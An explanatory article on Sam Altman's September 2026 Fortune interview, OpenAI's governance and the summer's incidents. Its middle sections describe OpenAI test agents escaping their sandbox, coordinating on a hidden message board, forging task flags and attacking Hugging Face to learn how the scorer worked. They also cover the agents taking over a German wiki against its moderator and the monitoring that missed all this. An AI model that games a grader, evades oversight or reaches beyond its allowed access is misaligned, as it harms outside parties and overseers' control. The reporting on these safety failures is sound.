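# Sam Altman's September 2026 Fortune interview on the strain of leading OpenAI and the pace of AI development

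## The interview and the company behind it

On 11 September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave an interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of the American business magazine Fortune. They met at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, San Francisco. Altman, then 41, co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Shontell recorded the conversation for her podcast, *Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry*. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) describes it as an "hour-long sit-down".

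The headline of Fortune's edited transcript, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), quotes Altman's remark about the burden of his job: "You get used to anything." The summary beneath it states, in the editors' words rather than Altman's, that safety and not business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves. The closest statement in his own words on the same page is in the caption to his photograph, where he affirms his belief in the technology and adds that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there".

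The interview was arranged weeks earlier, when reports first appeared that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had hacked into the company Hugging Face. By the day of the interview, a researcher had also resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Shontell began by thanking Altman for his time "after a wild week of news", and he replied that "they're all wild now".

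### What Fortune published

Fortune released the material over a little more than three weeks, starting with four pages on Saturday 12 September. The first, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), went up at 11 a.m. Eastern time and reported that the leading AI companies might be close to an agreement on safety. Shontell had asked Altman why he did not get into a room with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, but he would not describe private discussions.

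Shontell's own page followed at 12:38 p.m., with the video and a short introduction. She listed the questions she had gone to San Francisco to ask, including whether people can control more powerful AI and what Altman would do if he realised nobody could build it safely.

Jason Ma, Fortune's weekend editor, published two more articles that day. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) covered the company's postponed stock market listing. The later article, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026), covered Altman's idea for an agreement between the United States and China, which he thought could fit on one page. It would set rules on development, testing and alignment monitoring that each side had to meet before going further, and it would let both countries or an international body check compliance. Shontell asked whether a ban on recursive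 self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps upgrading itself, would be enough. Altman thought it probably would not.

On Monday 14 September, Shontell summarised the conversation in Fortune's morning newsletter, CEO Daily. Her item, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), repeats much of her Saturday introduction and adds one quotation from Altman. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026), published the same day, draws on a different part of the recording, about Altman's earlier career. Two more pieces returned to the delayed listing: *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) on Monday, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) on Tuesday.

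The edited transcript came out at 12:20 p.m. on Tuesday 15 September. It opens with a summary under three headings (when AI gets too powerful, the model that broke out, global coordination) and then gives the questions and answers in order. The last item, the magazine article of 5 October, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026), is a profile that rearranges the quotations around Shontell's account of the visit. She noted Altman's long pauses before and during his answers, which a transcript cannot show. She also found him "serious and thoughtful" and more genuine than most chief executives in interviews, so the piece is fairly warm.

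These pages do not always quote Altman in the same words. Fortune describes the transcript as "lightly edited for length and clarity", and the editing shows in at least one sentence. The newsletter and the magazine both quote Altman telling Shontell that "We are clearly, today, at a point on the curve" where AI promises a great deal and is also dangerous, but the transcript omits "today". That difference is minor. A more important one concerns his reason for not selling shares to the public yet, which Shontell quoted as "ill-timed" and Ma quoted as an "ill-advised moment", a somewhat stronger judgement.

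Readers can settle such questions by watching the video, which is the fullest record of the interview but may not be complete. Fortune dates it to the day of the interview and lists its length as 46 minutes and 6 seconds. Shontell put the interview at an hour, so either the magazine trimmed the recording or Shontell rounded up.

### OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It added a for-profit business in 2019 and in October 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, now named OpenAI Group PBC. Both have the same stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

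Artificial general intelligence, usually shortened to AGI, has no agreed definition. In the interview, Shontell defined it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. Altman accepted that definition, but said that many people define the term very differently and that arguing over the exact line can hide how much is changing.

Formally, the Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and the directors oversee the management, which Altman leads. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured separate rules for safety as part of the restructuring. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model and can halt its release, even when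 the model has stayed within OpenAI's own risk limits.

Altman told Shontell that if AI development had to slow down, he would be willing to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", and that this would be "not a hard decision". Under the terms described above, it should not be hard legally, because the directors above him must disregard shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety anyway. Altman made a similar point when he defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", arguing that the company needs it so that it can choose a course "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

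It is less certain how well the structure would work in practice. Transformer reported that the two boards were virtually identical at the time of the restructuring and that the Foundation's members largely deferred to Altman. A committee of the nonprofit can overrule the company, but it answers to much the same people. Accounts also differ on who can remove directors. According to Transformer's account of Jennings's terms, only the Foundation can appoint or remove them. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, agrees about appointments but describes the Foundation's right to remove directors as "non-exclusive", which would mean that others hold it too. The campaign thought that how OpenAI uses the structure may matter more than the legal text.

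Another limit is that Jennings's terms include no measure stronger than halting a model's release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it supervises. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* put its holding at about 26 per cent at the time of the restructuring, then worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. By October 2026 Shontell described OpenAI as worth "$730 billion and rising". The company's growth pays for the Foundation's charitable work, so slowing down would cost the nonprofit money as well as the investors.

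The nonprofit's board has used its power over Altman once. On 17 November 2023, under an earlier version of the structure, it dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He had spoken at a summit of chief executives the day before (Mollman, 2023, *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*). He was back in the post within days, and by 7 December he was describing the experience as useful preparation for public blame over lost jobs (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*). The board was able to remove its chief executive but could not make the removal last, which is a reason to be cautious about judging who is in charge at OpenAI from its legal structure.

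From 2014 to 2019, Altman was president of Y Combinator, an investment firm that takes small stakes in very young companies and advises them. He could warn a founder about a mistake, but he could not give orders. "At best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule," he told Shontell. In Sataua's article, he applies this lesson about the limits of his authority to OpenAI's dealings with governments and the companies around it, which all press OpenAI for different things.

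### The terms of the discussion

Altman's central statement in the interview was that he did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on "monitorability, alignment" and the ability to understand what a model is doing. AI developers largely agree on what these terms mean.

OpenAI's first GPT model could barely produce a few paragraphs of coherent text. By September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous in mathematics. Altman told Shontell that he had not expected that advance so soon.

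Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Altman says the model should follow "human values and the intent of its users". The Hugging Face incident showed a failure of alignment. During an OpenAI test, the system got out of its closed environment, entered another company's computers and came back with an answer. It was capable of finding an answer, but nobody at OpenAI had wanted it to do so that way.

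Monitorability is how well people can see and understand what a model is doing and why. In the same incident, for example, the agents left logs of their reasoning. Shontell quoted lines from when they discovered one another, including "There is a shared message board" and "They are a collective!" Logs like these let people reconstruct what happened, but they are less useful if nobody reads them until the break-in is over, and they would be useless if a model's written reasoning stopped matching its actions.

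A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the operator has to make the argument before starting the plant. Shontell reports that OpenAI's newest models can compare mortgage rates and submit the application by themselves. A safety case for releasing such a model might include trials in which it applied only for the loan the customer had chosen, a record of each step that staff can follow, and a demonstration that a person can stop the process halfway. According to Fortune's summary, Altman thinks OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible safety case. Because this rule covers training, a power to block releases would not be enough to enforce it.

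A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or releasing models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman told Shontell that the company had discussed further pauses as its models reached new levels of capability, to give work on safety and alignment time to advance. Altman also hinted at a pact between several companies, but Oreskovic pointed out that it was not clear whether the pact would forbid certain work altogether or only slow it down, or how anyone would monitor the companies that joined.

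## The events of July to September 2026 that prompted the questions

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It also gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the most they could do.

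Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and on 11 July began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents responsible ran on one research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only.

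OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of 11 July these made up the vast majority of agents active on the board. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments.

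Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes many agents that continued the attack days after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

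Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part. Another hesitated because the target was outside its task, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

The figures are estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They also did not cover events after 13 July, when the agents under investigation turned back to OpenAI's own network.

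Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, the day the intruders gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

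Eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's alert, and the company had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much that mattered. They accidentally wiped the board during repairs, and the agents rebuilt it. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

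OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model responsible and now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Altman told Shontell that the incident had surprised him. He considered it the company's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy, and recalled thinking, "Okay, we're in a different league now." The summary above the edited transcript uses "wake-up call" instead of "redirection", which is a weaker claim because a company can recognize a problem without changing course. Most of the evidence that OpenAI did change course comes from August.

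### The August pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Both companies paused some of their testing. In late July, workers at the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Altman was among the executives who said they supported pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

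On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be dangerously good at hacking, and slowed work on it. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously held back a model of its own over hacking ability. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its controls, but weakened that promise in February.

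OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for a two-week pause. The pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. Smaller training runs and tests continued under new controls. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), later wrote that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development", a broader pause than the company had described.

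The slowdown hindered OpenAI's work. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Asked about that delay in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman replied that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

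OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The restart came ten days after OpenAI announced the pause and two weeks before Altman told Shontell that the company could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on safety. He was therefore describing a limit the company had not yet reached, and OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September.

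### Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof

By 1 September OpenAI had resolved its doubts about Astra's hacking ability and rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating.

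OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company argued that the safeguards had improved along with the model. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

It also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and decoy systems that a model might attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of trials when it ran without its usual protections, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the fault that caused the July incident, but OpenAI had trained its newer models against this kind of behaviour and had warned that future incidents might look different.

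On 2 September, the day before GPT-6 Astra came out, Altman was already talking about what would follow it. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and expected the next generation to be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman greeted Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also called it AGI.

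Within days, by 8 September, OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result, an example of what it had not released. Engineers use the equations every day, but nobody had proved whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a reward of a million dollars. Altman's surprise at the result bears on his argument about pace, because a company that cannot predict what its next system can do has less time to prepare safeguards for it.

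OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reached a similar view in an essay. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

### More websites

Meanwhile, reporters were discovering that OpenAI's agents had used far more of the internet than the company had disclosed. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that they had taken over a small German wiki for programmers. The agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to the wiki over three months and fought the moderator who tried to remove them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged a misalignment incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German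 wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that agents had communicated without permission on more than ten additional websites. Nolan (2026) put the number at 12 or more in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Reuters judged that this activity fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. The reporters were at least as concerned that OpenAI had known about it for months and kept it secret.

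When Shontell asked Altman about this two days later, he resisted calling the wider set of incidents a total loss of control, but he said, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen." The word "total" makes his position easier to defend, because OpenAI's staff could still stop the agents and began doing so on 19 July. But for more than a week they had not known there was anything to stop, and OpenAI had warned in its own August report that models were now capable enough for "loss-of-control incidents" to be possible.

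### Coxon's resignation and the 10 per cent

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI for a total of three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He thought so because researchers who saw the dangers carried on for fear that a competitor would move faster.

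More than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts by the next morning. Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products seem powerful, but he insisted that his warning was no "marketing stunt". He had some evidence for this, telling Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he would gain nothing from a higher valuation.

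Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him publicly within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally the most worried.

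The press soon conflated these statements, although they differ. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes them. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", reporting other people's beliefs without giving a percentage. Hubinger gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's period runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends about four years after his post.

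Fortune sometimes confused the two statements. Oreskovic gave Hubinger's figure correctly, as more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Shontell's magazine article attributes each statement to the right person at the start, but then describes Altman as rejecting "a 10% risk of AI killing us all by the end of the decade", which neither man had estimated. The mistake makes the danger sound much closer. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how he would spread the risk over the decade, and his figure was a minimum.

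He also did not show how he had arrived at the number. Axios's editors called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is a fair criticism of the number. His statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is better evidence, because he runs the team that would be expected to have one.

### The staff meeting

On Wednesday 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. OpenAI said the same day that it was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements.

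On Friday 11 September, the day Altman met Shontell, Bloomberg reported that he had told OpenAI's whole staff that week that the company was open to slowing its most advanced work, possibly together with other AI companies, though he acknowledged that some might refuse. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI considering slowing the development of AI* (2026). The report is still credible, because Altman made much the same case to Shontell on the record that day. An Anthropic spokesperson had said on Thursday that the company wanted to work with the industry on the pace of new releases. On Saturday its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown.

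## What Altman has said about the strain of running OpenAI

By the time he met Shontell, Altman had been talking publicly about the strain of his job for almost three years. At first he talked mostly about the fight for control of the company, but later he talked more about the harm its products might do.

### From the dismissal to the Carlson interview

In December 2023, weeks after the board fired and reinstated him, Altman said he was "a little worn down" after "a long few weeks", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod* (2023). He said he did not mind that people had begun to project their fears about AI onto him. This was consistent with his claim earlier that month that being fired would make him better at taking blame.

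In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said more about his dismissal, calling it "quite a high-stress moment" and adding, "My company very nearly got destroyed." He thought it had helped to "build up some resilience" and had taught him what OpenAI needed from a board. He also expected more moments like it. Treating the crisis as practice made some sense, because it had lasted only days and he got his job back.

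In September 2025, Altman told the American political commentator Tucker Carlson that he had not had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched almost three years earlier. Fortune (2025) published its account of the conversation on 11 September 2025, exactly a year before Altman's interview with Shontell.

Much of his conversation with Carlson was about suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, had recently sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him to do it. Altman called the case a "tragedy" and said of suicide more broadly, "Maybe we could have been more proactive." OpenAI was considering calling the authorities when a child talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. Altman said this was not final and would conflict with users' privacy. He could also imagine ChatGPT telling terminally ill adults that assisted suicide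 was "in their option space" in countries where it is legal.

This is a different kind of responsibility from keeping a job. OpenAI had to choose rules for a very large number of conversations, and a bad rule could contribute to a death that Altman would never hear about. His remark about sleep may have been an exaggeration, but it does not suggest that he had got used to this part of the work by then.

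### Family, routine and a hard year

Early in 2026 Altman, who had recently become a father, told Fortune that raising a child was "significantly underhyped". His disciplined daily routine had "fallen to crap", Munis reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine*, and he unwound at weekends on a ranch without mobile phone service.

Fortune (2026) first ran a version of that article on 5 February. In it, Altman says, "I really wanted to get it right before, and do the best I could", and that he still does. He says he is not very concerned about how people will remember him, because the dead get "zero value" from being remembered. He hopes to have improved other people's lives and to have "felt useful".

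Laurie Segall, a journalist who first interviewed Altman more than 15 years ago, also asked him about parenthood and power in 2026. Her podcast page, *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman* (Mostly Human), describes the conversation as his first interview since OpenAI closed its video app Sora and made a deal with the US Department of War. According to Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*, Segall found him unwavering in his worldview and acutely aware of the stakes.

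Altman had written in a post that the past year had been hard, and that this was partly his own fault. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, an investor who hosts the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, read the line aloud at the start of an episode dated 28 July 2026 and asked him to explain it. The financial news site Wallstreetcn has a Chinese transcript of the episode alongside 龙玥's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

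Altman said that in early 2025 OpenAI was buying a great deal of computing power without knowing whether customers would pay for it, so it started consumer apps and media projects as another use for the chips. Revenue across the industry then rose so steeply that this precaution looked absurd to him, and OpenAI had taken on too many projects. He said the company had since narrowed its work to providing AI that other businesses could build on.

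*Sam Altman*, a post in the newsletter The AI Corner, opens by saying that Altman called the bad year "largely his fault". It later says "partly", which matches the transcript and means he accepted less of the blame. The same post predicted that the next twelve months might be OpenAI's best, so he was admitting to a mistake that he believed the company had already corrected.

He sounded more troubled about the Hugging Face break-in. He told O'Shaughnessy that it had affected him more strongly than any earlier safety incident, and that he was a little surprised more people were not as shaken. He said that if AI kept improving at this rate, developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

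Another podcast, *Relentless*, released an interview with Altman at about the same time. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI published a version of it, *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了*, by 闻乐 and 文婷 (2026). While OpenAI was developing Sora, Altman downloaded TikTok to learn why people found short videos so hard to stop watching. He began with ten minutes before bed and thought he could easily control it. Then one night he watched for an hour, and one Saturday he spent three hours watching on the sofa. He deleted the app and turned off his phone notifications.

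The host also asked how to cope with an industry in constant disorder. Altman answered that only practice helps. He said people can know that most problems have a solution and still need to live through many of them before they can stay calm. He thought young founders often lost control of their emotions because they had too little experience, which they could not get from books. Anyone who spent long enough in high-pressure work, he said, would learn to live with the chaos. QbitAI used AI to polish its Chinese text, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the answer is close in meaning to what Altman told Shontell about six weeks later.

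### "You get used to anything"

Fortune's editors chose this remark for the transcript's headline and wrote in their summary that Altman "opens up about the personal strain" of leading the company, so they were presenting it as a comment on how the job feels.

The headline omits the question Altman was answering, so it is unclear from the headline alone whether he meant the criticism, the hours or the responsibility for dangerous systems. Shontell did not mention the remark in her Saturday introduction or her Monday newsletter, which are both mainly about whether companies can build AI safely.

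She began the interview by asking how he felt about the future of AI. He replied that he had had "years—almost a decade" to get ready, and that he was "mostly grateful" to see many more people grappling with the issues that week. He thought the world was overdue for the conversation. His answer was calm, given that Coxon had resigned that week. But the Hugging Face break-in and the Navier–Stokes proof had both surprised him, so he seems to have been readier for powerful AI in general than for the particular things it did that summer.

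He also had a reason to put up with the strain. "I know this will be the most important work I ever touch," he says in Shontell's magazine article. He expects AI to transform energy, biotechnology and materials science, and eventually to lead to cures for all diseases. Someone who believes this can endure a lot of pressure, but may also find it harder to stop when they should.

### The lesson from Y Combinator

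Altman told Shontell, "We have all kinds of crazy pressure on us," and described some of OpenAI's negotiations with governments and other companies as tense.

Altman believes Y Combinator, where he could advise founders but not command them, prepared him for this. According to Sataua, when a founder behaved badly, Altman could point to the harm to the other companies in the group and ask for new norms. He called learning "how to govern versus run as an executive" a "very important lesson".

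He said that for OpenAI this means being "reliable partners to the world", so that others can understand what the company will do and see that it has considered their interests. OpenAI had not met that standard in the summer, when it kept quiet for weeks about its agents taking over a German wiki. Altman accepted that "We won't get every decision right", but promised that the company's decisions would benefit the world as well as OpenAI.

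The comparison with Y Combinator fits Altman's dealings with governments and business partners well, but it fits less well inside OpenAI, where he is an executive and his staff take orders. OpenAI's management could stop a training run, for example, and had done so in August. The limits on Altman's power outside the company explain some of the strain, but he is no less responsible for how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

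### Composure or habituation

The remark itself has drawn little comment. It could mean that experience has made Altman calmer under pressure, or that he has become so used to danger that he no longer reacts to it as he should.

Altman himself comes closest to making the case for composure, in his answer on *Relentless*. He was already saying in 2023 and 2024 that stress prepares people for more stress, which is consistent with that case, and Segall's impression that he understands the stakes also supports it. Such composure is useful in his job, because a chief executive who panics is unlikely to judge well whether to halt an expensive project.

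The worry about habituation is familiar from dangerous work, where people who spend years near a hazard without an accident can start to treat it as normal. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff missed the significance of early warning signs. That is evidence about the company, but only weak evidence about Altman's own state of mind. Coxon had also complained of researchers who carried on despite the dangers, but he blamed competition rather than habit.

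Altman's career gives another reason for concern, because being right against advice can lead a person to discount warnings. He told O'Shaughnessy that when OpenAI first tried to buy computing power on a huge scale, nearly every cloud company, chipmaker and energy supplier he called thought the plan was crazy. Demand then exceeded even OpenAI's expectations. That kind of success builds confidence, and Altman admitted in the same conversation that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. The suppliers were warning him about money, but a mistake about safety could harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

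Altman's comments on the Hugging Face break-in are the best evidence that he had not become numb. In July he said he was surprised that others were not more shaken by it, and in September he still described it to Shontell as a turning point. But he was speaking publicly, and his company had just caused a serious accident, so he had good reason to sound concerned whatever he felt.

On 5 October Fortune reported, in a headline listed on its *Sam Altman* page, that Altman thought the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI. Accepting some harm for the sake of a benefit can be a deliberate choice, as it is with cars and many medicines, so this view is not necessarily a sign of habituation. Someone who sees the danger clearly might still make the wrong choice.

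The quote in the transcript's headline, "You get used to anything," suggests only that Altman finds the strain more familiar than he once did. It does not show that he is sleeping better or that he thinks the risks have fallen. Part of the strain he has described is worry about harming people. If that worry has become easier to live with, he may be handling it better or he may be worrying less, and the quote is consistent with both.

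## The argument that safety must set OpenAI's pace

Altman's state of mind would matter less if OpenAI had good rules for deciding when to slow down. Fortune's editors summarised his position as a rule that safety, "not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves". His own statements are scattered and mostly weaker than that.

In one of his statements closest to this argument, Altman was speaking about the whole industry. He told Shontell that AI companies must not allow "egos or incentives for profit" to stand in the way, Oreskovic reported. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that he put safety above momentum in an August interview with TIME and admitted to "some missteps". On 2 September he told Axios he suspected that OpenAI would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". That is a forecast, which could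 come true simply because accidents kept interrupting the company's work, whereas the editors' version is a commitment to slow down on purpose.

Neither version means that OpenAI has to move slowly. If safety research went quickly, the company could too.

Put in order, Altman's answers to Shontell make an argument with four steps:

1. A 10 per cent risk of human extinction is unacceptable.
2. OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case.
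3. OpenAI cannot now push capabilities much further without progress on monitorability and alignment.
4. If safety and investors' interests conflict, safety wins, and OpenAI's structure exists to allow this.

Most people would agree with all four commitments, but Altman has mostly not specified the details that determine whether they would ever stop OpenAI from doing something profitable.

### What risk would be acceptable

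Altman was probably rejecting the estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had published three days earlier. A sensational Chinese article about the video, 新浪网's *突发，OpenAI今年不上市了！* (2026), reports that he rejected a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, which fits Hubinger's wording better than the "end of the decade" in Shontell's magazine article. Oreskovic used the looser phrase "catastrophic AI outcome".

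Altman commits himself to little by refusing a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since almost nobody would accept one, and it would be more informative if he named the highest risk he would take. In Shontell's paraphrase, he told her that "no gamble with humanity is OK", which puts the acceptable risk at zero. Taken literally, that would rule out OpenAI's whole business, because Altman told Vanity Fair that the chance of AI ending civilisation was not zero, as 赵 reports in *Altman深度访谈*.

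He gave a more usable answer on Politico's podcast *Decoded*, where he said to "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand" in exchange for the benefits and for people's liberty, but not "the really catastrophic risk". According to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he was prepared to accept harms including scams, misuse and even major hacks. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, and thought severe restrictions would deny them its benefits.

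Altman separates risks by the kind of harm, not by its probability. The damage from a scam is limited, while extinction is permanent. But one model can carry both kinds of risk. A very capable agent might save its users thousands of hours, help a few criminals and have a one in ten thousand chance of permanently escaping human control. Altman's distinction does not settle whether OpenAI should release that agent, because someone would still have to decide how high a chance of losing control is acceptable.

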